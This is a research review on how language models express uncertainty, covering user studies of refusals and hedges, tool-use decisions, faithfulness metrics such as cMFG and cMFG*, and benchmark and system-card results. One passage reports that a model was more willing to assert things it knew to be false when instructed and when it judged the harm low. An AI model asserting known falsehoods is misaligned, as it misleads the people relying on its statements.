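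Recent evidence shows that people strongly dislike refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed 599 people 18 replies each, including correct answers, deliberately false ones and, for most participants, two or four refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more common.

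At most 22% of the replies in this experiment were refusals, far below the 59% in the simulation at an AUROC of 0.71. Developers who want satisfied users therefore have a strong incentive to keep their models from abstaining that often. But satisfaction is a poor guide to what helps people, and the experiment did not include hedged answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a model's answer with an explanation and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was correct. With the models' default explanations, participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made participants more confident without improving their judgment.

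In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and people were more confident when the wording was more certain. To simulate a model that hedges faithfully, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

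Yet people's own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but most lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

Hedges may help more when people can look things up. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which people answered yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI system and could also search the web. When the system used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people relied less on its wrong answers, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. However, the system was right only half the time, and people without it reached 74%. The researchers had also placed the hedges without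 regard to whether the answers were right, so some of the benefit may have come from people trusting an unreliable system less.

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether the placement of hedges matters. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and decided whether to accept the model's choice of piece. The table covers the four groups who could not see the board, each with about 42 people.

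| Message from the model | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

For the third group, the researchers used the correct solutions to place hedges on about half of the errors, which no deployed model could do. For the fourth, they based the hedges on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty. Those hedges did more harm than good, reducing acceptance of right choices by 19 percentage points and of wrong choices by only 7, compared with a description alone.

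This was an unusually hard case, because GPT-4.1's confidence separated right choices from wrong ones no better than chance on the study's moves. One reason the signal was weak in this task is that look-alike pieces caused many more errors but barely increased the models' uncertainty. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' confidence was more informative, and hedges that matched that confidence did improve people's judgments. So when confidence is a poor guide to correctness, abstaining to avoid errors means losing many correct answers, but hedges also become less useful. The case for hedging over abstaining tends to understate this weakness of hedges.

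More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. Villavicencio and colleagues showed 192 people AI answers, half of them wrong, to eight difficult medical questions, with uncertainty displayed in different ways. Colouring individual words by their uncertainty made people agree with the AI more, and showing an uncertainty score for each reasoning step made them less likely to check other sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The study tested visual displays rather than hedges in sentences, but its results are a reason not to assume that local hedges will make people more careful.

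There is also a case for withholding some answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that being able to consult an AI system nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, even in an experiment where all the available AI answers were wrong. A hedged answer still gives people something to repeat, so abstention may be safer when a wrong answer would do serious harm and readers cannot check it.

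### When an agent should search

Yona and colleagues argue that search tools don't make hedging and abstention unnecessary, even though models with tools switched on scored almost perfectly in tests by Haas and colleagues. In their view, tools free a model from having to hold every fact but create a control problem. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as running searches, must decide when to search and what to believe when the results conflict with its own answer.

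A simple rule shows how confidence could guide the first decision. Let p be the chance that the model's own answer is right, q the chance that it will be right after a search, V the value of a right answer and c the cost of searching. A search is worthwhile if:

(q − p) × V > c

If V is 1, q is 0.95 and c is 0.10, the agent should search whenever p is below 0.85. At 60% confidence, a search gains 0.35 on average, which is more than c, but at 90% it gains only 0.05, which is less. The rule fails when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that is 95% sure Australia's capital is Sydney would not look it up, even if it could report its confidence faithfully.

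According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), agents often search or run code when they don't need to, which adds cost and delay. The paper tested agents in 18 environments where only some tasks need a tool. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones, and asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool reduced accuracy on hard tasks.

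A probe that predicted from the model's internal activity whether a tool was needed worked better. The system then began the model's reply with a sentence that steered it toward or away from calling the tool. On a realistic search benchmark, this cut calls by up to 56% with no loss of accuracy. The result supports the view that models contain useful information they don't use, although detecting the need for a tool is easier than detecting whether a particular answer is true.

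To decide which tool calls are needless, researchers must estimate how well the model would do on its own. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), which studied mathematics problems and a Python interpreter, used the model's average success over 1,024 attempts without the tool. Tool calls should become rarer as that average rises, but the method does not give an exact point at which a call stops being worthwhile. To also catch agents that use tools too little, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests them on tasks that require tools, tasks that do not, and tasks that combine the two.

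Confidence could also help an agent decide which source to trust. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is 90% sure of the first, and a web page that is right 80% of the time gives the second. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the first answer are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, so it has a 69% chance of being right. If the model were only 60% sure, that chance would fall to 27% and the agent should accept the page's answer. An agent that overstated this 60% confidence as 90% would wrongly keep its own answer. The calculation would also be wrong if the model had learned the same mistake that the page repeats, because their errors would not be independent.

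There is much less evidence for this second use. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) notes that most methods decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what the tool returns. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem because an agent that blindly trusts its sources scores well as long as the sources are right. Yona and colleagues suggest penalising agents for searching for facts they already know, or for trusting a source that contradicts such facts, even when the final answer is correct.

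## How is faithful expression measured?

Researchers score how faithfully a reply expresses uncertainty by comparing the model's intrinsic confidence in each claim with the confidence the wording conveys. Yona and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2024. Later studies changed parts of it, so their scores are not always comparable.

### From 20 samples to one score

Liu and colleagues follow these steps when they test a model:

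1. The model answers a question, and software splits the answer into sentences.
2. The model answers the same question another 20 times, starting afresh each time.
3. A second model, the judge, compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 others. Another answer gets a mark of 0 if it is consistent with the sentence, 0.5 if it is unrelated and 1 if it contradicts the sentence.
4. The researchers average the 20 marks and subtract the result from 1. This gives the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentence.
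5. They take the gap between intrinsic and expressed confidence for each sentence, average the gaps, and subtract the result from 1.

For an answer with L sentences, this gives:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |expressed confidence − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose that 12 of the 20 further answers are consistent with a sentence, 4 are unrelated and 4 contradict it. The average mark is (12 × 0 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/20 = 0.30, so the intrinsic confidence is 0.70. If the sentence's decisiveness is 0.95, the gap is 0.25 and the faithfulness is 0.75. Adding "probably" might lower its decisiveness to about 0.69, which would raise its faithfulness to 0.99.

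Papers differ in how they treat unrelated answers. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions, which would raise the intrinsic confidence in the example to 0.80. Liu and colleagues define a middle score for unrelated answers, but they prompt the judge to answer yes or no. A judge that followed the prompt would have to count each of the four unrelated answers as a yes or a no, so the intrinsic confidence could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. The difference hardly matters for one-line answers, because nearly all of them address the same point. It matters more for a biography that mentions a prize the other 20 versions leave out, because a judge that answered "no" would be treating the omission as doubt.

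Yona and colleagues look for contradictions between answers because requiring equivalent answers would count differences in detail as uncertainty. If half of a model's answers give Barack Obama's birthplace as "Hawaii" and the other half give it as "Honolulu, Hawaii", the answers are not equivalent, but they don't conflict.

*MetaFaith* used 20 samples because earlier work had found little benefit in taking more, but the estimate is still noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of repeating a claim and states a confidence of 0.50, 20 samples will often split 12 to 8 or 9 to 11. The average gap between the sampled rate and the stated confidence is about 0.09, so this perfectly faithful model would score only about 0.91 on such claims.

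### Scoring the words

When a model states its confidence as a number, as in the first stage of RLMF, researchers can read it directly from the reply. When the model uses words, they ask a judge model to rate how decisive each sentence sounds, and include scored examples in the judge's prompt. In the prompt used in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin et al., 2026), a sentence saying that someone was "probably" born in a certain town scores 0.689, and one that calls the odds "about even" scores 0.506. Such scores come from studies of how people interpret these phrases.

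How closely a judge's scores match people's ratings depends heavily on the choice of judge and prompt. *MetaFaith* added hedges to 300 short answers and compared the judge's scores with people's average ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67 with the new prompt but only 0.21 with the 2024 setup. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. In a similar test, Gani and colleagues reached 0.88 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The cheaper Flash-Lite reached 0.83 when it scored 20 texts at once, but 0.44 when it scored them one at a time. Liu and colleagues use Flash-Lite to score hedged answers, but with a different prompt and after repeating the checks from *MetaFaith*.

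These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the example scores in Gani and colleagues' prompt appear to come from the same survey as the ratings used to test it. On longer passages, which people had rated separately, the correlation was 0.63. A high correlation is also not enough, because faithfulness depends on the size of the gap. Gani and colleagues' best judge had a mean squared error of 0.019 on short answers, or a typical error of about 0.14. Even random errors of that size lower the score of a model that hedges correctly, because a gap in either direction counts against it.

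Gani and colleagues tell the judge to give refusals the maximum decisiveness score, and one of their examples scores "not enough information" at 1.0. This is probably because decisiveness measures how firmly a reply makes its claim. "There is not enough information" admits uncertainty about the answer, but it is a firm claim about the question, and it is the right answer if the question is unanswerable. Under this rule, a refusal is faithful if the model refuses every time. If only 6 of the 20 further replies refuse and the rest give answers that contradict the refusal, its faithfulness is 0.30.

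Yona and colleagues instead leave unanswered questions out of the score, as does *MetaFaith*. A model can therefore remove difficult questions from its score by declining them, so readers need the refusal rate too. In the 2024 experiments, models declined about 1% of questions under a plain prompt and up to 10% when asked to express uncertainty.

People also disagree about what hedges mean. Yona and colleagues plotted the middle half of survey responses for each phrase next to the judge's score, but the faithfulness score uses a single number for each sentence. If half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half 80%, a judge might score it at 0.70. A model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.70 would then get a perfect score for saying "likely", although every reader would misjudge its confidence by 10 percentage points.

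Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, object that scores of this kind also ignore how the meaning of a hedge changes with context. They add that a model might use "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. They instead define a hedge by the model's own usage. If a model writes "I think" in 50 sentences and its intrinsic confidence in them averages 0.80, then "I think" means 0.80 for that model on that task. They tested whether this value holds for new questions and other tasks, and found that it holds less well across tasks. This test can show that a model uses hedges consistently, but hedges with meanings specific to the model would help only readers who had learned those meanings.

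### Combining the scores: cMFG and cMFG*

The simplest score for a whole dataset is the model's average faithfulness across its answers, but this favours models whose intrinsic confidence is usually high. If a model never hedges, even when it is guessing, and its intrinsic confidence averages 0.90, its average faithfulness is also 0.90.

Yona and colleagues therefore introduced cMFG, short for conditional mean faithful generation, which gives each level of intrinsic confidence the same weight. In the usual implementation, researchers sort answers into ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the faithfulness in each bin, and then average the ten results:

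cMFG = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀)/10

Here f₁ is the average faithfulness in the first bin, and so on. Some bins may be empty, which can distort the score. Liu and colleagues describe a model whose intrinsic confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and whose wording matches that confidence perfectly. Six of the ten bins are empty, and if researchers fill them with a default value of 0.5, the model scores only (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.70.

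Their replacement, cMFG*, sorts the answers by intrinsic confidence and divides them into groups with equal numbers of answers, so that no group is empty. It then weights each group by w, the width of the range of confidence it covers:

cMFG* = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The model in the example now scores 1. The change removes cMFG's penalty on models with a narrow range of confidence and still keeps a large cluster of similar answers from dominating the result.

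Liu and colleagues report that RLMF beats the training and prompting methods they compared it with on both cMFG and cMFG*, but when scores are closer, the ranking can depend on the measure. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on cMFG (0.59 to 0.54) but lower on cMFG* (0.66 to 0.70).

The new weights can also make the score depend on few answers. Suppose a model's confidence ranges from 0 to 1, but only 100 of its 1,000 answers are below 0.5. With ten groups, those 100 answers determine half of the score. If most of them are just below 0.5, the score also contains very little information about how the model words the answers it is least confident in.

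### What a constant answer scores

Liu and colleagues state that a faithfulness of 0.5 corresponds to "random or constant expressed confidence" unrelated to intrinsic confidence. This is true of a model that always expresses full confidence, but a model that always expresses 50% confidence scores much higher. The following calculation is not from their paper.

Suppose that intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the model always expresses the same confidence, c. A share c of the answers has an intrinsic confidence below c, with an average gap of c/2. The remaining share, 1 − c, lies above c, with an average gap of (1 − c)/2. The score is therefore:

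1 − c²/2 − (1 − c)²/2 = 0.5 + c(1 − c)

This is 0.50 at c = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.75 at c = 0.5. The table shows two other cases under the same assumption.

| Expressed confidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 plus half the intrinsic confidence | 0.75 |

Yona and colleagues make the narrower claim that a model scores 0.5 if it always answers decisively or chooses its level of decisiveness at random. The claim about random decisiveness holds if the model picks either 0 or 1 at random, but not if it picks uniformly from the whole range between them.

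The table applies to both cMFG and cMFG* when the model's intrinsic confidence covers the whole range. When the range is narrower, always expressing the same confidence scores even higher on cMFG*. If intrinsic confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0, always saying 0.8 leaves an average gap of only 0.1 and scores 0.90, while always saying 1.0 scores 0.80. In general, the best constant scores 1 − r/4, where r is the width of the range. So one model could reach a cMFG* of 0.80 by hedging well and another without any useful hedging.

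A reliability diagram can tell these apart by plotting the average expressed confidence at each level of intrinsic confidence. Perfectly faithful answers follow the diagonal, and constant expressed confidence gives a flat line. Of the two models in the table that score 0.75, one would have a flat line at 0.5 and the other a line that rises steadily from 0.5 to 1. A reader who learned the second model's scale could recover its intrinsic confidence exactly. Liu and colleagues publish diagrams for PopQA, a set of questions about mostly little-known people and works, from which they also drew their main training questions. Results on other datasets need separate diagrams.

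A diagram of average expressed confidence against intrinsic confidence cannot replace the score, because averages hide scatter. A model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.5 might express a confidence of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its average would lie on the diagonal, but every reply would be off by 0.5. Publishing the score of the best constant confidence for each dataset next to the model's own score would make the two easier to compare.

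### Is consistency the same as belief?

Consistency sampling measures how often a model repeats a claim. This fits what Yona, Geva and Matias mean by "I am confident", but it is weaker evidence of what a model believes.

Yona and colleagues' method for measuring intrinsic confidence ignores any doubt expressed in the sampled answers. It counts "I think he was born in 1961" as agreement with "He was born in 1961". If a model gave that hedged answer all 20 times, its intrinsic confidence would be 1.0 and its hedge would count as unfaithful. A person could give the same answer every time and always doubt it, but the method excludes this possibility for models by definition, because it treats their hedges only as reports of confidence and never as evidence of it.

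Samples can also disagree for reasons other than doubt. Asked when a Harry Potter film came out, a well-informed model could give the date of the world premiere or of the release in a particular country. Yona and colleagues tried to exclude such ambiguous questions, although they relied partly on rules of thumb to find them. Agreement can mislead too, because a model may consistently give one answer in one setting and a different answer in another, as in the experiments by Simhi and colleagues.

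Other methods estimate confidence from a model's internal probabilities. *MetaFaith* excluded these and other alternatives from its main experiments because they agreed poorly with decisiveness in preliminary experiments. That is a questionable reason for choosing consistency. The study was meant to test whether wording matches confidence, so choosing the confidence estimate that best matches the wording may make models look more faithful than they are.

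The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.60 and another with 0.40 at a temperature of 1. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the first to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. At a temperature of 0, the model gives the first answer every time, so its intrinsic confidence is 1.0 and "probably" becomes an unfaithful hedge, even though the model's knowledge has not changed.

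Studies use different settings to generate answers. Liu and colleagues generally use a temperature of 1.0 but follow the developer's recommended settings for Qwen3 models. *MetaFaith* obtained the 20 further answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequences of words instead of sampling at random. This finds likely answers, but counting them does not show how often the model would give each one. If the aim is to tell users whether they would get the same answer again, random sampling at the setting they actually use is the natural choice.

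The judge that checks consistency seems to cause less error for short answers. Yona and colleagues compared its confidence scores with scores based on their own labels for 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.97. Liu and colleagues checked 300 judgments by their judge, Qwen3-32B, and reported nearly 100% accuracy.

### Long reasoning traces

Ordinary resampling works badly on the long traces that reasoning models write before they answer. Two traces for the same problem may take different routes, so a step in one may have no counterpart in the other. Steps also depend on earlier ones, so a calculation may look certain only because the model has already made a doubtful assumption.

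Gani and colleagues deal with this by resampling one step at a time. They split a trace at its blank lines and score the decisiveness of each step. To estimate the model's confidence in the seventh step, for example, they give the model the question and the first six steps, and let it continue ten times for up to 200 tokens. Their estimate is the share of continuations that the judge rates as consistent with the original seventh step. They do this for at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and the last, which still requires up to 200 continuations. As a check, they evaluated up to 100 steps per trace and found that random selections of 20 gave almost the same results for a dataset as a whole.

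This makes the steps comparable, but the score then measures how stable a step is given everything before it, not how sure the model is of its final answer. If a model makes a wrong assumption in the third step, all the later steps may follow from it reliably and get high scores. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that could solve a problem equally well by algebra or geometry may continue in different ways without being uncertain.

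Gani and colleagues compare this estimate with two others. RCC combines the probabilities of the words in a step, using the model's internal activity to judge which parts are relevant to the previous step. It then averages the result with the running confidence from earlier in the trace, giving 40% weight to the current step and 60% to the previous value. If the running value is 0.90 and the next step scores 0.50, the new value is 0.74.

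For each token, DeepConf averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the five most probable candidates. The average is high when one candidate is far more probable than the rest. To get a score from 0 to 1, Gani and colleagues divide by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 based on the range of values in early tests. The score can't be read directly as a probability. For example, if the leading candidate has a probability of 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the score is only 0.46. A different divisor would change every gap between confidence and decisiveness, and therefore the faithfulness score.

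The three estimates often differ for the same text. Across individual steps, the rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for resampling. The choice of estimate can also change which model looks more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, had a higher cMFG* than QwQ-32B with RCC and DeepConf, but a slightly lower one with resampling. Gani and colleagues recommend using several estimates because reasoning models may not have a single underlying level of confidence for their words to match.

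## Does what current models say match their confidence and their accuracy?

How certain current models sound matches their intrinsic confidence only loosely, and it is also a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Researchers test these two problems separately. The most thorough tests of faithfulness cover models released between 2024 and early 2026. They do not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but a public benchmark measures how often these models answer wrongly when they could have declined.

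### Hedging with and without a request

The widest test of faithfulness is the benchmark in *MetaFaith*, which covered 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which included trivia about little-known people and works, unanswerable questions, school science and mathematics. Each did this with a plain prompt and with four prompts that asked it to express uncertainty, for example directly or as a person would. The table gives average cMFG scores (1 is perfect) for six of the models.

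| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Across all 16 models, the averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 under the plain prompt. The models often wrote no hedges, and their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when their confidence was very low. Asking for hedges raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. These higher averages are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best prompt for each model and dataset after seeing the scores. No single wording of the request was best for every model.

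Even these scores are low. None of the 16 averages reaches 0.75, the score a model with evenly spread confidence would get by always expressing 50% confidence. The models hedged when asked to, but mostly not on the answers that needed hedging.

The researchers also compared each model's average decisiveness with its average intrinsic confidence across the datasets and prompts. Only the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.65) and an early training stage of Tülu 3 8B (0.40) showed a clear positive correlation. The correlations for the other 14 models were between −0.22 and 0.23. Most models therefore did not hedge more on the datasets where they were less sure, though these averages don't show which answers within a dataset they hedged.

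Rankings of individual models are less reliable. On HaluEval, a dataset about detecting hallucinations, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 with and without a request to hedge, while most other models scored about 0.5. Excluding HaluEval, Gemini's average with the best prompts would be 0.67, the highest of the 16 models. Bigger models did not consistently score higher. Tülu 3 70B scored below the 8B version, and the smallest Qwen model had the highest average of all under the plain prompt.

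The effect of post-training depends on the prompt. With the best prompts, Tülu 3 8B's average score rose from 0.52 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.53 after preference training and 0.55 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With the plain prompt, the averages after the same stages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. Later training seems to have made the model slightly better at following a request to hedge, but it doesn't seem to have made the model hedge more faithfully when it isn't asked to.

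### Faithful wording on unreliable confidence

Results from the same benchmark show that a faithfulness score cannot replace a measure of factual calibration. For each model, *MetaFaith* also correlated cMFG with the Brier score of the model's intrinsic confidence. Lower Brier scores are better, so the correlation would be negative if faithfulness and factual calibration improved together. It was positive for all 16 models, ranging from 0.04 to 0.66, although many of the individual correlations were too weak to rule out chance. Models tended to be more faithful on the datasets where their confidence predicted correctness less well.

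One possible reason is that on datasets with easy questions, a model is usually sure and usually right. This produces a good Brier score but few low-confidence answers, and cMFG gives those few as much weight as all the others.

The researchers also added three methods for improving factual calibration to a basic request to hedge, and tested them with four models on four datasets. Without these methods, cMFG was between 0.51 and 0.62. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number learned from other questions, had mixed effects. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model recall facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence, lowered cMFG to between 0.17 and 0.29. SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant words of an answer, lowered it to between 0.10 and 0.17. SAR's low scores may come from its different estimate of confidence rather than from worse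 hedging. That explanation fits Fact-and-Reflection less well, because that method changes what the model writes.

### Do hedge words have stable meanings?

Liu and Cohan ran their test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 datasets. The test defines each hedge by how the model itself uses it.

Researchers asked models for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. They kept the phrases that a model used at least ten times in a task, and counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. They then measured how far each phrase's average confidence was from the model's intrinsic confidence in new sentences, in the same dataset and in others.

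| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets | Spread between phrases | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The errors show that hedges keep their meaning fairly well within a dataset but less well outside it. GPT-5's average error more than doubled outside the dataset. A user who worked out what its "probably" meant in history questions could not safely assume it meant the same in science questions.

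The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their average. If GPT-5's phrases averaged 0.80 on some dataset, a spread of 0.16 would put most of them between about 0.67 and 0.93. Gemini 3.1 Pro's would lie even closer together, so its phrases conveyed almost the same confidence.

Liu and Cohan argue that a narrow range of confidence cannot explain this bunching, since intrinsic confidence usually ran from 0 to 1 within a task. But a range depends only on the extremes. If a model were almost certain of 95% of its answers, its confidence could still run from 0 to 1, and every phrase would have a value near 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors would then have little to do with its choice of words, because predicting high confidence for every sentence would produce errors just as small. Comparing the phrases with that simple prediction would show how much information they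 add.

The last column gives the rank correlation between datasets, which is 1 if a model's phrases have the same order of confidence in every dataset. It was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed about the same for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

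Prompts that improve hedging by human standards do not fix this. Liu and Cohan tried one from *MetaFaith* on four models, and the spread between phrases shrank in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### Faithfulness inside reasoning traces

Reasoning models write long traces, and much of the text sounds hesitant. Gani and colleagues scored the individual steps of these traces in seven models, using competition mathematics (AIME), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), legal tasks (LegalBench) and multi-step reasoning problems (MuSR). Most model and dataset pairs had about 1,000 questions. They mainly compared DeepSeek-R1-8B with QwQ-32B.

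| Average cMFG* | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| RCC (word probabilities and internal activity) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| DeepConf (token probabilities) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Resampling each step | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Gani and colleagues call this moderate faithfulness, which may be generous, since always expressing the same well-chosen level of confidence can also score 0.75. The comparison is rough, because that figure assumes evenly spread confidence and Gani and colleagues average the gaps over the steps of a trace. Still, models could get scores of this size even if their wording hardly responds to their confidence. Correlations across whole traces do not settle the question, because decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf's confidence estimate but only 0.10 with the estimate from resampling.

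The models did not become reliably more faithful as they approached an answer. Over a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1-8B's expressed confidence moved slightly further from its internal confidence, while QwQ-32B's moved closer. Two kinds of prompt that had helped ordinary models barely changed the reasoning models' average faithfulness scores, although their answers became more accurate.

### Does confident wording mean a right answer?

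Gani and colleagues recorded accuracy as well as decisiveness, so their data can show whether models sound less certain on tasks where they fail more often.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1-8B: decisiveness | DeepSeek-R1-8B: right answers | QwQ-32B: decisiveness | QwQ-32B: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.83 | 63% | 0.75 | 87% |
| LegalBench | 0.67 | 76% | 0.62 | 82% |
| MuSR | 0.67 | 64% | 0.54 | 65% |
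| SuperGPQA | 0.74 | 40% | 0.68 | 47% |
| HLE | 0.68 | 6% | 0.55 | 11% |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded as decisive on HLE as on LegalBench, although its accuracy was 6% on HLE and 76% on LegalBench. QwQ-32B sounded too cautious on three datasets and too confident on two. Its average decisiveness (0.63) nearly matches its average accuracy (59%), so the averages don't show the gap of more than 40 percentage points on HLE.

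The decisiveness scores average over all the steps of a trace, so these gaps are not strictly calibration errors. A model can state nine correct steps firmly, make one mistake and reach a wrong answer. The steps on HLE may therefore warrant more confidence than the final answers. But this does not explain why the tone barely changed between a task the model usually got right and one it almost always got wrong.

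Hedge phrases carry some information about difficulty, but readers can't easily use it. Liu and Cohan found that the intrinsic confidence behind a given phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. The correlation was above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models, but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So for several models, "probably" goes with more confidence on easy material than on hard material, but readers see the same word in both cases.

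Confidence stated as a number can mislead too, as Ma and colleagues found in models trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

### What developers report

System cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, tend to report how often the model answers or declines factual questions. This is related to calibration but doesn't measure it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that, without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and still higher than those of all other Claude models. The newer model therefore answered more questions without clearly improving its balance of right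 over wrong answers.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. That leaves roughly 27% that it answered wrongly, about twice the share on which it was unsure. We can't tell from these numbers whether it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

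Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. In such cases, the model's firm wording comes from the instruction and is not evidence of its confidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November card for the next version, which describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In a biology and chemistry exercise, the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. This finding concerns judgments about research ideas and does not show how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy on factual questions.

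### What AA-Omniscience measures

The most current source for comparing developers is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score, so the test removes the incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks to make guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

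When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Scores have since risen a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly. Models score almost the same on public and private questions, which suggests that memorising published questions does not explain the results.

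Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate evidently does not require much knowledge, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

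Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it fails to get right. If 79% of its answers are right and its main score is 67, about 12% are wrong and 9% are partial or missing, so its hallucination rate is roughly 12/21, or 57%. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, came first on the main score but 15th on hallucination rate.

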